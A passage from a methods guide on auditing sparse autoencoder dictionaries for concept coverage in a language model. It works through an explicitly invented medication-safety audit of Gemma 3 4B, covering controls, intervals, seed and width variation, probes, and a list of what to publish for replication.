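Failing to find a latent for a concept doesn't justify saying that the model doesn't represent the concept at all. A probe on the raw activations is still essential, because it often shows that the information is present. On Imagenette, a set of photographs, Zhang and colleagues report an F1 of 0.998 for a linear classifier on the raw representations. The best combinations of latents reached 0.897 in TopK dictionaries and 0.752 in ReLU ones. They scored the classifier on its own training data, which inflates its score, but the gap is too large to treat a missing latent as missing information.

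Auditors who train extra dictionaries on a small budget shouldn't judge them by reconstruction alone. According to *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, reconstruction can appear to have converged while the decoder directions learned from different seeds are still hardly more alike than they would be by chance.

A claim that switching off a latent has no effect is also a negative finding, so it needs a positive control, meaning an edit that should have an effect. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* used directions chosen from the model's gradients to affect the relevant token. The test detected 90% of them in Pythia-160M, but in Pythia-410M they often had the wrong effect, so a negative result there would be weak evidence. The choice of test also matters, since 65% of latents had the expected effect when activated where they were normally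 silent, compared with 45% when switched off.

### An invented audit from start to finish

The results in this example are invented. An auditor wants to know how many medication-safety concepts have their own latent in a dictionary for the chat version of Gemma 3 4B. The auditor draws 200 headings at random from a list of 3,000 in a drug-safety handbook and writes a definition for each.

The auditor chooses the Gemma Scope 2 residual-stream dictionary at layer 17 with 64k latents and a target L0 of 50, and fills in its provenance record. A concept counts as covered if the latent that scores best on one half of the examples has an AUROC of at least 0.80 on the other half. Each half has 100 positives and 100 near misses.

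The dictionary reproduces the publisher's quality figures, and 120 of the 200 concepts pass. No concept passes when the auditor shuffles the labels, and a control dictionary with a frozen encoder covers 38. Coverage is therefore 60%, with a 95% interval of

$$0.60 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{200}} \approx 0.60 \pm 0.07,$$

or 53% to 67%. The only inputs to this formula are the coverage and the number of concepts. The interval estimates how far the result might be from coverage of the full list, using the same dictionary and test. If the auditor tested all 3,000 headings, this uncertainty would disappear, but a different passing mark could still change the result a lot.

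The auditor measures the other sources of variation by repeating the search on the same 200 concepts, changing one setting at a time. Suppose four dictionaries trained with other seeds are available at this width and L0.

| What changes | Settings | Concepts covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | Five dictionaries | 120, 113, 124, 117, 121 | 56.5–62% |
| Width | 16k, 64k, 256k, 1m | 101, 120, 131, 128 | 50.5–65.5% |
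| Passing mark | 0.75, 0.80, 0.85 | 139, 120, 94 | 47–69.5% |

The number of covered concepts changes little between seeds, but the list of covered concepts changes more. Of the 141 concepts covered by at least one of the five dictionaries, 98 are covered by all five, so coverage of the other 43 depends on the seed. The auditor should say so before naming any of those 43 as covered or missing.

Merging these ranges into one wide 95% interval would be wrong. A probability makes sense for the concepts because the auditor drew them at random. But the auditor chose the widths and passing marks, so their ranges only describe the results at those settings.

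The auditor then examines the 80 concepts without a latent in the original dictionary. A linear probe on the raw activations detects 66 of them at layer 17. For the other 14, the auditor tries layers 9, 22 and 29, and the probe detects nine. It doesn't detect the remaining five at any of the four layers.

The auditor also makes one causal claim. A latent for maximum daily doses has a held-out AUROC of 0.91. On 300 new questions that mention a dose above the limit, the model warns about the dose in 62% of its answers. When the auditor switches off the latent and keeps the reconstruction error, the model warns in 41%. Similar-sized edits to 100 random latents never lower the rate by more than 3 points.

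A weak version of the conclusion would be:

> The dictionary contains many latents related to medication safety.

This is true but tells the reader almost nothing. An overstated version would be:

> Gemma 3 4B understands 60% of medication-safety concepts (95% interval 53–67%) and does not represent the rest. It relies on a dedicated feature to warn about overdoses.

This treats a dictionary's coverage as the model's understanding, and the probe results contradict the claim about the rest. The model still gave most of its warnings with the latent switched off, and the auditor hasn't tested whether the edit worked through the model's usual pathway. A correct version would be:

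> In one dictionary for layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B's chat version (64k latents, target L0 of 50), 120 of 200 randomly drawn medication-safety concepts (60%) had a latent with a held-out AUROC of at least 0.80. The 95% interval of 53–67% accounts only for the sampling of concepts. The share ranged from 56.5% to 62% across five seeds, including the original, and from 50.5% to 65.5% across four widths. It fell from 69.5% to 47% as the AUROC threshold rose from 0.75 to 0.85. A control dictionary had such a latent for 19% of the concepts. Of the 80 concepts without one in the original dictionary, linear probes detected 75 at one or more of four layers. Failing to detect the other five does not show that the model lacks them. Switching off one latent for maximum daily doses lowered the rate of dose warnings from 62% to 41% on 300 questions.

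If there's room for only one sentence, the auditor could write that this dictionary had a latent for about 60% of the sampled concepts, and that the figure ranged from 47% to 70% under the other settings tried.

### What another outsider needs to repeat the audit

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, describe two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a network. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that differences in method had made them impossible to compare. To avoid this, an auditor should publish:

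- the provenance record of every dictionary searched, including any that the auditor tried and dropped
- the full concept list, with its source, the sampling method, the definitions and the date the auditor fixed it
- the labelled examples, the split into halves, and any chat formatting added to the texts
- the rule for turning token values into one value per text, and whether those values come from before or after the threshold
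- the matching rule, the score, the passing mark, and any other marks tried
- the chosen latent's number and its scores for every concept, including the failures
- the results for shuffled labels, control dictionaries, raw dimensions and linear probes, with the probes' training settings
- the formula for each edit, the tokens it changed, the replacement values, the treatment of the reconstruction error, the prompts, and the effects of random edits and positive controls
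- the code, the software versions, and the random seeds for sampling, splitting and training
- the assumptions behind each causal claim, and a result that would count against it

Each interval also needs a note on what it measures. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), which proposes criteria for evaluating interpretability research, asks researchers to explain what kind of variability their error bars capture. It also accepts a replication if the results are within 5% of the original, which here would mean between 114 and 126 covered concepts. Someone with the same files should get much closer than that, and a larger difference would suggest the auditor left a step out of the description.
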